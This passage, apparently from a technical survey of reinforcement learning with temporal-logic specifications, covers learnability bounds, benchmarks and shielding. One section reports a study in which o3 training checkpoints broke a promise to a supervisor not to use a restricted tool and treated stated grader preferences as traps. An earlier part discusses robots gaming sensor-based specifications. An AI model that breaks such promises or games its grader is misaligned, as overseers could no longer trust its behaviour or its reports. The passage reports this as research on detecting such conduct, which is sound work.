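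The sensor can also be wrong without any action by the robot. Suppose it falsely reports "dock" with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of earlier steps. With probability 1, it will do so infinitely often, and a robot that never docks will satisfy GF dock. Requiring five reports in a row lowers the chance of a false signal to 10⁻¹⁵ at any given time, but such signals still recur infinitely often over an endless run. By contrast, if a hazard sensor has any constant rate of false alarms, even a robot that avoids every hazard satisfies the safety specification G ¬hazard with probability 0.

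A numerical bound helps with the first problem. If the robot must dock at least once every 50 steps, one that never docks has about a 95% chance of failing within the first 50 steps. Bounds do not stop deliberate tampering, but the designer can make it harder by requiring signals that are difficult to fake together, such as the sensor's signal and a charging current. The specification can also forbid tampering, but only through another label, which needs its own reliable source.

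### Identical runs with different aims

Suppose one robot docks to keep its battery charged, and another docks to satisfy whoever inspects the log. As long as someone inspects the log, both behave identically, so they satisfy every specification with the same probability. They may behave differently once inspections stop.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides evidence that trained language models can differ in this way. In the paper's terms, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. When the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, reward-seeking and well-intentioned models can behave identically.

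To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate.

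In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then cannot finish its task without that tool. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the rates at which they broke the promise:

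| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

One could write the promise as the temporal specification G(promised → G ¬tool). The late version would satisfy it in 91% of attempts under one belief and 13% under the other, so a good result under the first belief would be weak evidence of how the model behaves under the second.

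The versions tested had no safety training, so the rates do not describe the o3 model that OpenAI released. Training on either set of documents also made the early version break its promise less often, which is one reason to compare the two copies with each other and not with the original. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models to please a known party (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party in all three cases.

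Specifications can still detect a difference in aims if the tests include situations where those aims lead to different runs. Creating such situations is difficult when the model can recognise them. In some trials where the prompt stated the grader's preference, models treated the statement as a trap and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. Højmark and colleagues therefore used training, rather than the prompt, to instil beliefs about the grader's preference.

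## Can an agent learn to satisfy a specification from finite experience?

Suppose a robot has practised in its building for a million steps, and its designer wants to know how good the learned policy is. For discounted rewards, some algorithms guarantee that the policy is probably close to the best one after a number of samples that the designer can calculate beforehand. For most omega-regular specifications, no algorithm can guarantee this unless the designer already knows something about the transition probabilities.

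### What the guarantee promises

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The learner takes N samples and outputs a policy π. It has a PAC guarantee if, in every environment,

$$\Pr\Big\{J_\varphi(\pi)\ \ge\ \sup_{\pi'}J_\varphi(\pi')-\varepsilon\Big\}\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

With ε = δ = 0.05, at most one training run in twenty may produce a policy whose satisfaction probability is more than 0.05 below the best. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them. Yang and colleagues also require N to grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

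An LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary. The half of this theorem showing that finitary formulas are learnable is fairly easy to prove, because a single reward at the horizon captures such a formula, and PAC algorithms for finite-horizon rewards already exist. A robot can therefore learn "no hazard during the first 1,000 steps" with a guarantee. A longer horizon still requires more samples, which the definition of learnability permits because the constants in its polynomial can depend on the formula.

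### Two buildings that look the same

For the other half, Yang and colleagues use two environments that a learner may be unable to tell apart. Suppose a robot must press one of two buttons at each step. Usually nothing happens. In building 1, the left button opens a door to the charger with probability p, and the right button opens a trapdoor to a pit with the same probability. In building 2, the buttons' effects are swapped. The specification is F charger. In each building, always pressing the button that opens the door satisfies it with probability 1, however small p is.

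1. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, because a press that leads to the charger in one building leads to the pit in the other. If ε is below 0.5, no policy can be within ε of the best in both.
2. If every sampled press has done nothing, the data are equally likely in both buildings. The learner then has the same chance of choosing any given policy in each, so in at least one building its chance of having chosen a good policy is at most one half.
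3. The chance that N samples all show nothing is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In that building the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ, which must not exceed δ.

Rearranging gives

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.05, this is roughly 2.3/p:

| p | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,300 |
| 0.000001 | 2.3 million |

Both buildings have three states and two actions for every p, so the learner can't tell from what it knows which row applies. For any N the designer fixes, some p makes it too small. Loosening the tolerance doesn't help, since the bound is the same for ε = 0.49 as for ε = 0.01.

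Learning to satisfy "never" fails for the same reason as learning to satisfy "eventually". In these buildings, a run under any policy ends at the charger or in the pit with probability 1, so never entering the pit (G ¬pit) has the same probability as eventually reaching the charger (F charger).

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every other non-finitary formula by relabelling the buildings. If a formula is not a guarantee property, some run satisfies it by repeating a pattern forever, but a change after any number of repetitions could still lead to a violation. For GF dock, the pattern is staying at a dock and the change is leaving for good. In the counterexample, the panel is at a dock, and one button leads to another dock while the other leads to a room without one. If a formula is not a safety property, some run violates it, but a change at any point could still make the run satisfy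 it. Only finitary formulas are both guarantee and safety properties, so every other formula has a run of at least one of these two kinds.

Alur and colleagues proved at about the same time that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. Their learner outputs a policy after every step, and all but N of these policies must be within ε of the best. N can be any function of the known quantities, polynomial or not. In their counterexample, a robot can stay in its bay or move permanently to an annex. In one building the bay is safe forever and the annex carries a small risk at each step, and in the other the risk is in the bay. If the risk is small enough, the learner will probably see no hazard during the first 2N + 1 steps and so cannot adapt its policies to the building it is in. For N = 1 million, a risk of one in 20 million per step is small enough. Each policy is bad in at least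 one building, so more than N of the first 2N + 1 policies are bad in the same building, which violates the guarantee.

### The effect in experiments

Yang and colleagues also checked whether existing algorithms behave as the theorem predicts. They tested the reward schemes of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues on the two-button problem, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 values of N from 10 to 100,000. They repeated each of the 105 settings until they had a precise estimate of the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best. In a second environment, adapted from a case study in Sadigh and colleagues' 2014 paper, p ranged from 0.9 to 0.6 and N from 3,540 to as many as 150,000.

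For each p, the chance of success rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N increased. The number of samples needed for a 0.9 chance of success rose steeply as p decreased. The algorithms therefore work given enough samples, but someone who doesn't know p can't tell how far along the curve a particular training run is.

The theorem concerns the worst environment of a given size. Alur and colleagues note that algorithms for LTL have worked well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

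### Telling the learner something about the environment

A guarantee becomes possible if the designer can supply a suitable number. Palasamudram and colleagues list three that researchers have used: the smallest transition probability, a mixing time and an expected distance.

A learner that knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities can work out how many times to try an action before concluding that it has seen all the possible outcomes. Suppose the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01. If an action could take the robot out of a group of states, the chance of trying it 688 times without ever leaving would be below 0.001. After 688 such attempts, the learner can treat the action as staying in the group, which lets it recognise end components. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger gave a PAC algorithm based on this bound in 2019.

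A map of which transitions are possible is not enough by itself. Suppose that when a button works, the correct one leads to the charger with probability 0.9 and to the pit with probability 0.1, and the wrong one does the reverse. The two buildings now have identical maps, but the learner still can't tell them apart until a button works.

The second kind of number measures how long the robot takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi define an ε-recurrence time T in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023). It is roughly the time after which finite runs match the recurrent behaviour of infinite ones with high probability. Given T, their algorithm handles any omega-regular specification with a number of samples polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement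 Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, give the bound as

$$|S|^3\,|A|\,T^3/\varepsilon^4,$$

up to constants and logarithms. For 1,000 states, four actions, T = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 4 × 10¹⁹ samples. Experiments by Perez and colleagues suggest that this kind of bound is too pessimistic.

The third kind is the expected conditional distance, which Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee introduced in 2024 for reachability. It is small if some best policy reaches the target quickly on average in the runs where it succeeds. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies it to games against an opponent and shows how it restores a finite horizon. If the distance is at most L, ignoring everything after step

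$$H=\frac{2(L+1)}{\varepsilon}$$

lowers the probability of reaching the target by at most ε/2, because few successful runs can take much longer than average. The learner can then solve the finite-horizon problem with tolerance ε/2. For L = 50 and ε = 0.1, the horizon is 1,020 steps.

If no such number is available, an algorithm can still report the best ε it can justify within a time budget. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues that does this for guarantee properties, but warn that the reported ε may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

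### Objectives that fade with time

Another option is to change the objective. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) consider objectives that give each infinite run a bounded score. Such an objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, because the learner can ignore everything after step H and solve a finite-horizon problem.

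Discounted rewards meet the uniform continuity condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the maximum total is 100, and everything after step 459 adds less than 1. The score for GF dock is 1 for runs that satisfy the formula and 0 for the rest. It fails the condition because no finite prefix of a run determines the score. When every score is 0 or 1, two scores within 0.5 of each other must be equal, so the uniformly continuous formulas are exactly the finitary ones.

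The result also covers reward machines with discounting, the two-factor scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, and geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator applies only up to a randomly chosen horizon. But the guarantee applies only to the substitute objective. With fixed discount factors, the two-factor scheme reliably yields a policy that is nearly optimal for those factors. Whether that policy is also good for the specification depends on the unknown probabilities.

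### Learning in the limit

Alur and colleagues also define a weaker goal, convergence in the limit. A learner meets it if, with probability 1, it outputs an infinite sequence of policies whose satisfaction probabilities approach the best possible value. They left open whether any algorithm achieves this for all LTL formulas.

Le and colleagues gave one in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, and it works for every omega-regular specification. It uses their reward machine to turn the specification into a limit-average reward, then solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it calls a PAC algorithm with

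$$\gamma_k=1-\tfrac1k,\qquad \varepsilon_k=\tfrac1k,\qquad \delta_k=\tfrac1{k^2}.$$

The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so the failures eventually stop with probability 1. As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, a nearly optimal policy for the discounted problem must at some point be exactly optimal for the limit average.

The algorithm by Palasamudram and colleagues, published in 2026, works directly with probabilities. It treats reachability, which they regard as the core of every omega-regular problem. In stage k, the learner guesses that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, sets ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ as well, samples accordingly, and outputs the best policy for its estimated model. From some stage on, it outputs only optimal policies, for three reasons:

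- Once 1/2ᵏ is below the true smallest probability, the guess is valid, so every later stage has a PAC guarantee.
- The learner considers only policies that assign one action to each state. There are finitely many of these, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once ε is smaller than the gap, a policy within ε of the best is itself a best policy.
- The failure probabilities 1/2ᵏ have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

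In the building where the left corridor leads to the dock loop with probability 0.9, the smallest probability is 0.1 and the gap is 0.9, so both conditions hold from stage 4. But someone who knew only the size of the building, and that its probabilities are multiples of 0.1, would have to use a worst-case bound on the gap. With D the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any one action, Palasamudram and colleagues prove that the gap is at least

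$$(2D)^{-2|A||S|}\;2^{-2|S|}.$$

For six states, two actions and D = 10, this is about 10⁻³⁵, which a learner reaches only at stage 116.

In theory, each stage also needs a very large number of simulations. The proof allows for a case where the robot must take a particular random action, and get a particular unlikely outcome, in every state on the way to the transition it needs to see. If half of its actions are random, seeing such a transition once at stage 4 takes about 69 billion simulations on average, even with six states and two actions. The published implementation therefore makes practical adjustments.

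On nine standard benchmarks, the learner had a good policy long before it could show that the policy was good. The policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case, but the bounds on the best probability converged much later. On a model of the dining philosophers, a resource-sharing problem, the bounds began to close only at about stage 16.

### Q-learning without a discount

The methods of Le et al. and Palasamudram et al. usually store an estimate for every transition. For 1,000 states and four actions, that is up to 4 million numbers. Quasar, the algorithm in Chang and Bansal's *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), needs only 4,000 values and 4,000 visit counts. It is ordinary Q-learning without a discount factor. It fixes the value of the target at 1 and of every other final state at 0, and learns the remaining values from samples.

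Q-learning normally relies on the discount factor to shrink errors at each update, and without one it can permanently overestimate the value of waiting. To rule out endless waiting, Chang and Bansal assume that there are no end components outside the final states, so every run must end. Let T(s) be the longest expected time to the end from state s under any policy. Each step uses up one unit of this time, so if the errors are divided by T(s), an exact update shrinks the largest of them by a factor of at least

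$$\beta=1-\frac{1}{\max_s T(s)}.$$

If the longest expected time is 100 steps, β is 0.99, and the environment has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99. The learner doesn't need to know T.

Merging end components, as a planner does, would make any environment meet this assumption, but it requires knowing which transitions are possible. Three of the nine benchmarks contained such components, which the experimenters merged before training.

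The better of two versions stores each episode and updates the values backwards from the episode's last step. The table shows how many samples this version and the staged method of Palasamudram and colleagues needed before the error in the estimated best probability stayed below 0.01. Each run could take up to 36 hours.

| Benchmark | Best probability | Quasar, backward updates | Staged method |
|---|---|---|---|
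| ij.3 | 1 | 5 | 28 million |
| Rabin | 1 | 7 | 930 million |
| FireWire | 1 | 215 | Not reached |
| Pacman (merged) | 0.551 | 10,000 | Not reached |
| CSMA (merged) | 0.5 | 10 million | Not reached |
| Zeroconf (merged) | 0.00002 | 1 | Not reached |

The tiny sample counts are less impressive than they look. On a first visit, Quasar replaces the old estimate entirely, so a single successful episode can set the estimate at the start to 1. This is correct on the six of nine benchmarks where the best probability is 1, but the estimate could jump to 1 in the same way if the best probability were 0.551. On Zeroconf, the initial estimate of 0 is already accurate enough. Pacman and CSMA are the real tests, and Quasar did well on both, though CSMA took 10 million samples. The table also compares estimates of the best probability rather than policies, and the staged method finds good policies well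 before its estimates settle.

The order of the updates matters a lot. On FireWire, where the target is at least 76 steps away, the version that updates forwards still had an error of 1 after 280 million samples.

### Counting the mistakes made while learning

PAC guarantees and convergence in the limit judge the policies that a learner outputs. Regret measures the cost of learning by adding up, over all episodes, how far each policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the best:

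$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\sup_{\pi}J_\varphi(\pi)-J_\varphi(\pi_k)\Big).$$

A learner is regret-free if its average regret per episode approaches 0. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (Majumdar et al., 2024) gives such an algorithm, first for formulas of the form "avoid this until you reach that". For general LTL formulas, the algorithm starts by working out which transitions are possible, which requires a known lower bound on the transition probabilities. It then finds the end components of the product and learns to reach the good ones.

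Palasamudram and colleagues point out that a regret-free learner may use bad policies infinitely often, for example in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 episodes it would have used 100 bad policies, and its average regret would be at most 0.01. That average would keep falling even though the bad episodes never stopped. With probability 1, their own algorithm eventually stops outputting bad policies, but there is no guaranteed limit on how many it outputs first. Regret may matter more when a robot learns on the job, while the final policy matters when the robot is trained in a simulator before the policy is installed.

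### Returning forever, with a constraint

Wagner and colleagues study a robot that must maximize the probability that it keeps servicing some locations, while keeping its probability of returning to a charging station infinitely often at or above a threshold q. They assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state, whereas a robot learning without one would have to travel to each state first.

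Constraints like these can require a robot to act randomly. Suppose a door leads to the charger or to a pit with probability one half each, and the owner accepts at most a 0.1 probability of ending in the pit. The best policy goes through the door with a total probability of 0.2. A robot that bases each choice only on its current state either never goes through or eventually does with probability one. Instead, the robot needs to choose at random once, at the start, and keep to the result. Wagner and colleagues prove that, whenever some policy meets the constraint, there is an optimal policy that chooses at random between two policies that use only the current state but may randomise their actions.

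Up to constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs

$$\frac1p+\frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples for each pair of a state and an action. B is an upper bound on the expected time before the robot settles, and p is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities inside end components. With B = 100, ε = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the two terms are 1,000 and 40,000. With p = 0.000001, the first term rises to a million and dominates. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better.

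For reachability, the second term is enough. In the two-button buildings, a tiny p also means a long wait, which already makes B large. Recurrence is different because a rare transition can determine whether the robot is able to return, yet have no effect on how soon it settles. In the earlier example with the risky corridor and the lift to the dock, the best choice for GF dock depends on whether the lift ever comes. The robot settles quickly in either case, but if the lift comes only once in a million steps, finding out that it comes at all takes about a million samples.

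If B and p are unknown, the designer can run the algorithm repeatedly, each time with more samples, a larger assumed B and a smaller ε. The policies then converge in the limit, but again the designer does not know when.

### Using a guarantee that has no date

With probability 1, all the staged method's policies are optimal after some point, but the method cannot detect when it has reached that point. In the two-button buildings with p = 0.000001, its assumption about the smallest probability first becomes valid at stage 20. If no button has worked by stage 10, its data look the same as they would if the buttons were disconnected, and its choice between the buttons is no better than chance.

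Convergence in the limit is therefore a reason to trust an algorithm, but not any particular policy it produces. An algorithm that converges eventually corrects its mistakes, whereas a plain reward for each marked transition can favour the wrong policy however long training lasts.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what the robot does while it learns. Chang and Bansal stress that their guarantee applies to the policy that always takes the highest-valued action, not to the exploring robot, which keeps taking random actions at a fixed rate. If random actions can always lead to a hazard, a robot that never stops exploring will violate G ¬hazard with probability 1. The robot must also be able to start again after a failure, which it cannot do if it is stuck in a pit. Both problems are reasons to train in a simulator, but the policy then converges to the best one for the simulator, which may differ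 from the best one for the building.

For deployment, a conditional guarantee that applies after a known number of samples is more useful. Once the staged method has taken the samples prescribed for stage 10, its designer can state that the policy is within 0.001 of the best with probability at least 0.999, provided no possible transition has a probability below about 0.001. Engineers can easily check this condition in a simulator whose probabilities they wrote themselves, but it is much harder to defend in a physical warehouse, where a wheel that locks once in 100,000 moves is enough to make it false.

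## How well do trained neural networks satisfy such specifications?

The algorithms with guarantees store numbers for individual states or transitions. A robot whose position, speed and distance readings vary continuously has infinitely many states, so it needs a neural network, which can choose an action in situations that did not occur in training. The guarantees do not apply to such networks, and most evidence of how well they satisfy specifications comes from simulated test runs.

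### What the network receives and chooses

A network that learns a single formula usually receives the robot's sensor readings and the current state of the automaton. Early work of this kind, such as Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate's *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), learns on the product of the environment and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. For continuous actions, the same group turned to hierarchical learning, where separate components handle separate stages of a task. Voloshin, Verma and Yue point out in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) that hierarchical methods can be short-sighted, because a component that completes its own stage quickly may leave the robot badly placed for the next one.

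The automaton's guess, or jump, such as the move from Watching to Committed for FG lane, becomes an extra action that doesn't move the robot. For discrete actions, the network has one more output. For continuous actions, Voloshin and colleagues have the network set the probability of jumping. If no jump occurs, the network samples a speed and direction from a normal distribution as usual. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) also blocks jumps that would fail at once, such as committing to the lane while outside it.

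### Why rewards are rare

The main practical obstacle is sparse reward. Suppose a robot must visit four stations in order and receives a reward only after the fourth. If an untrained robot has a 10% chance of finding each successive station before time runs out, it completes the round in about one episode in 10,000. Until its first success, every episode earns zero reward, so the network has nothing to learn from.

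Voloshin and colleagues get more training data from each step by exploiting the fact that the automaton is fully known. When the robot moves from s to s′, their method computes what the automaton would have done from each of its states and stores all the results as if they had happened. With the 24-state automaton for the warehouse owner's three demands, one real step yields 24 training examples. A robot that reaches the fourth station by luck can therefore learn as if it had already visited the other three. Compared with the same learner without it, this counterfactual replay clearly sped up learning on four of five tasks, including a grid world, a Pacman game and steering between coloured regions. It made little difference on the fifth, driving round a circular track. Voloshin and colleagues report learning curves and sample paths but no success rates.

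Later methods deal with sparse reward in other ways:

- CyclER, a 2024 method, rewards progress along a cycle of the automaton before the robot completes it.
- DeepLTL trains on a curriculum. On a grid of letters, the agent first learns to reach one letter while avoiding another. It moves on when it succeeds 95% of the time, and ends with sequences of three.
- Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *PlatoLTL*, add simple measures of how close the agent is to making a label true, without changing which policy is best. They apply this to robot arms and groups of drones.
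- *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) learns movements from demonstrations instead of rewards. The automaton then selects among proposed movements according to their predicted outcomes.

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* does not use an automaton. One network, the predictor, takes the run so far as input and estimates the chance that the robot will satisfy the formula later. A second network chooses actions from the current state and the predictor's internal values. To learn more from rare successes, training weights each run by the exponential of ten times its reward, so before normalisation a run with reward 2 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with reward 1.

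On a simulated four-legged robot with two GF demands, one response demand and two safety demands, this method reached an average reward of 0.0905, against 0.0724 for CyclER and 0.0566 for counterfactual replay. Both baselines had access to the automaton. The lead over CyclER is weak evidence that the new method is better, because it is smaller than the spread reported for CyclER's own runs (0.0216). The predictor appears to learn what an automaton would have stored, because a linear classifier recovered the automaton's state from the predictor's internal values 99.6% of the time. It can also learn some tasks that require unbounded counting. In a grid world where the agent had to complete one errand n times and then another n times, four of five training runs reached n = 9. CyclER, with an automaton that counted to 15 and needed 137 states, reached n = 2.

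### Formulas that the network has not seen

Training a new network for every formula is slow, so researchers also train one network to follow formulas it did not see during training. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gave the network the formula itself, as a tree of operators and labels, and rewrote the formula after each step to leave only what remained to be done. Its tasks were drawn from sets of up to about 10³⁹ formulas. The method handles only tasks that end, because it signals success when the formula has become "true". GF dock, which requires the robot to dock infinitely often, never becomes "true", because what remains is still GF dock whatever the robot has done so far.

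DeepLTL removed this restriction. During training, the network receives random sequences of labels to reach and labels to avoid, without any formulas. Given a formula, the method builds the automaton, lists the paths that lead to an accepting cycle, and turns each into such a sequence, with the cycle repeated a few times. The agent follows the sequence with the highest value according to the network.

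Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that learns to reach one label at a time and plans a route through the automaton. On six formulas in ZoneEnv, where a robot steers among coloured circles, DeepLTL succeeded in 90% to 98% of episodes, GCRL-LTL in 85% to 89% and LTL2Action in 14% to 93%. DeepLTL also needed fewer steps.

That speed reflects a deliberate choice in DeepLTL to discount every step, so a fast route can score higher than a more reliable one. At the discount factor used in ZoneEnv, 0.998, saving 53 steps is enough to outweigh a one-in-ten chance of never arriving.

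### What overtook these methods

Three methods have since improved on parts of DeepLTL. GenZ-LTL, from *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), shows the network only the next label to reach and the labels to avoid until then. Hand-written code reduces the sensor readings to those two categories, so the network doesn't have to learn about each colour separately. SemLTL, from *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026), describes each automaton state by the meaning of the formulas attached to it. StructLTL, from *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), replaces DeepLTL's sets of labels with short logical formulas such as "in region A and carrying a vase".

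In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) reimplemented six methods in one framework and trained each ten times in four environments. Three of these are LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid; a simulated seven-jointed robot arm that must touch coloured spheres; and a warehouse where a robot carries vases and crates between regions. The table gives average success rates on tasks that end.

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Arm | Warehouse |
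|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 | Not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| SemLTL | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| StructLTL | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GenZ-LTL, full readings | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| GenZ-LTL, reduced readings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not applicable |

GCRL-LTL does at least as well as DeepLTL wherever both apply, which reverses their order in the DeepLTL paper. Errors in the new code probably don't explain the reversal, since its ZoneEnv results were within 1.1 percentage points of the original programs' results for every method. The newer set of formulas is broader and harder, so the rankings evidently depend on the choice of formulas.

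GenZ-LTL's near-perfect scores depend on the hand-written reduction. Without it, the success rate on the arm falls from 1.00 to 0.45. The method also cannot plan beyond the next label. In one test, the agent chooses between two one-way conveyor belts. Both lead past the early targets, but only one leads to the last. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, no better than always taking the same belt. In a version of ZoneEnv where entering a purple circle removes all the green ones, GenZ-LTL succeeded 70% of the time and StructLTL 93%. However, StructLTL's success rate on the arm drops sharply with more than nine labels, while GenZ-LTL with reduced readings is unaffected. Jackermeier and colleagues conclude that no tested method can plan ahead, handle many labels and work without hand-written preprocessing all at once.

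*SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026) measures how far performance falls on formulas unlike those in training. In ZoneEnv, LTL2Action's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.04, DeepLTL's from 0.84 to 0.71 and GenZ-LTL's from 0.98 to 0.96. GenZ-LTL shares authors with *SpecRLBench*, and StructLTL shares authors with *Jaxolotl*; each method does well on the benchmark it shares authors with. But GenZ-LTL also leads three of the four columns in the *Jaxolotl* table.

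In all these tests, the simulator supplies perfectly accurate labels. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) instead trains an agent to recognise the labels while it learns to act.

### How experiments score tasks that never end

A task such as "reach blue, then green" stays satisfied once the agent completes it, so the success rate estimates the probability of finishing before the cut-off. That probability is a lower bound on the probability of ever finishing. A finite episode cannot show whether an agent satisfies a GF (infinitely often) or FG (eventually always) condition, so experimenters count visits to accepting states instead.

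Guo and colleagues report no success rate for endless tasks. They give the share of episodes that break a safety demand and the average number of accepting visits in the rest. These are their results for recurrence tasks in ZoneEnv, such as returning to blue and green forever without entering yellow or magenta:

| Method | Episodes with a violation | Accepting visits in the other episodes |
|---|---|---|
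| GCRL-LTL | 46% | 30.3 |
| DeepLTL | 34% | 44.6 |
| GenZ-LTL | 4% | 54.9 |

Leaving out the failed episodes makes unsafe methods look better. If they counted as zero, DeepLTL's average would be about 29 and GenZ-LTL's about 53. Even a 4% violation rate is high for a specification that begins with G ("always"). If the same risk applied to each further stretch of the same length, the chance of completing 100 stretches without a violation would be 1.7%.

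Ranking policies by their average number of visits can also give the wrong order for GF, because this average is the same quantity as a plain reward of 1 per marked transition.

Cycles completed on recurrence tasks need to be counted separately, because an agent can succeed on most tasks that end and still complete few cycles. In the warehouse environment, SemLTL succeeded on 83% of the tasks that end but completed only 0.2 cycles per episode on the recurrence tasks, where StructLTL completed 3.1.

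A high count is evidence that the robot usually completes that many rounds in an episode of that length. It also gives some reason to expect the robot to keep going, since most of these policies depend only on the current readings and the remaining task. If the environment stays the same, the next round should go much like the last. But short episodes can easily miss a rare failure. With a 1% risk per round of getting stuck for good, the robot would eventually get stuck and fail to satisfy GF dock, yet it would complete all five rounds of a five-round episode 95% of the time.

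For FG demands, the score is the number of steps the robot stays in the right place after it commits. For "eventually stay in blue forever", DeepLTL averaged 563 steps and GCRL-LTL averaged 266. *Jaxolotl* uses a similar count and reports ZoneEnv averages of 573 for StructLTL and 30 for GCRL-LTL. A higher score does not always mean the robot came closer to satisfying the formula. In a 1,000-step episode, a robot that commits at step 50 and drifts out at step 900 scores 850, while one that commits at step 400 and stays until the end scores 600. Only the second can still satisfy the formula along the path chosen in its automaton.

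Voloshin and colleagues prove a bound that shows how much such near misses matter. They train with eventual discounting, which, like biased discounting, discounts only at accepting visits. If π_γ is the best policy under this reward, then

$$\sup_\pi J_\varphi(\pi)-J_\varphi(\pi_\gamma)\ \le\ 2m\log\frac1\gamma,$$

where m is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that violate the formula. With m = 10 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.2. In a finite MDP m is finite, but with infinitely many possible policies it can be infinite. Some policies may then keep up a convincing cycle for as long as one likes before failing, and Voloshin and colleagues remark that nobody could tell these from the best policies "until the heat death of the universe". They call measuring a trained policy's satisfaction probability an open problem outside finite environments,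 and suggest asking instead that a system behave as required for a long but finite time.

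## How can a trained policy be proved or forced to comply?

Test episodes cannot show that a trained network will always avoid the hazard zone or keep returning to the dock forever. For stronger assurance, a designer can place a shield between the network and the robot's motors to override bad actions, or look for a proof that covers the whole infinite run.

### Blocking unsafe actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield by solving a game in which the robot picks actions and the environment picks any outcome a model allows. They compute the set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks every action that might lead out of this set.

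Suppose a ramp two squares long slopes down to the hazard zone, and a robot on the ramp can only roll downhill. Just west of the ramp is a landing, where the robot can move north, east or west. East leads onto the ramp. So does a move north if the wheel slips, because the robot then ends one square to the east. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Start with every square outside the hazard zone.
2. Remove the lower ramp square, where every action leads into the zone.
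3. Remove the upper ramp square, where every action leads to the square just removed.
4. Stop, because every remaining square has at least one action that cannot lead out of the set. On the landing, that action is west.

The shield therefore blocks north and east on the landing, although the hazard is still three squares away. It allows any other action that keeps the robot in the set.

A shield can also be active during training, so that a robot can explore at random safely. In the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, only the unshielded learners incurred penalties for violations, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. Computing the shields took two seconds or less. A shield that replaces the learner's unsafe choices has to stay on after training, because the learned policy may still propose them.

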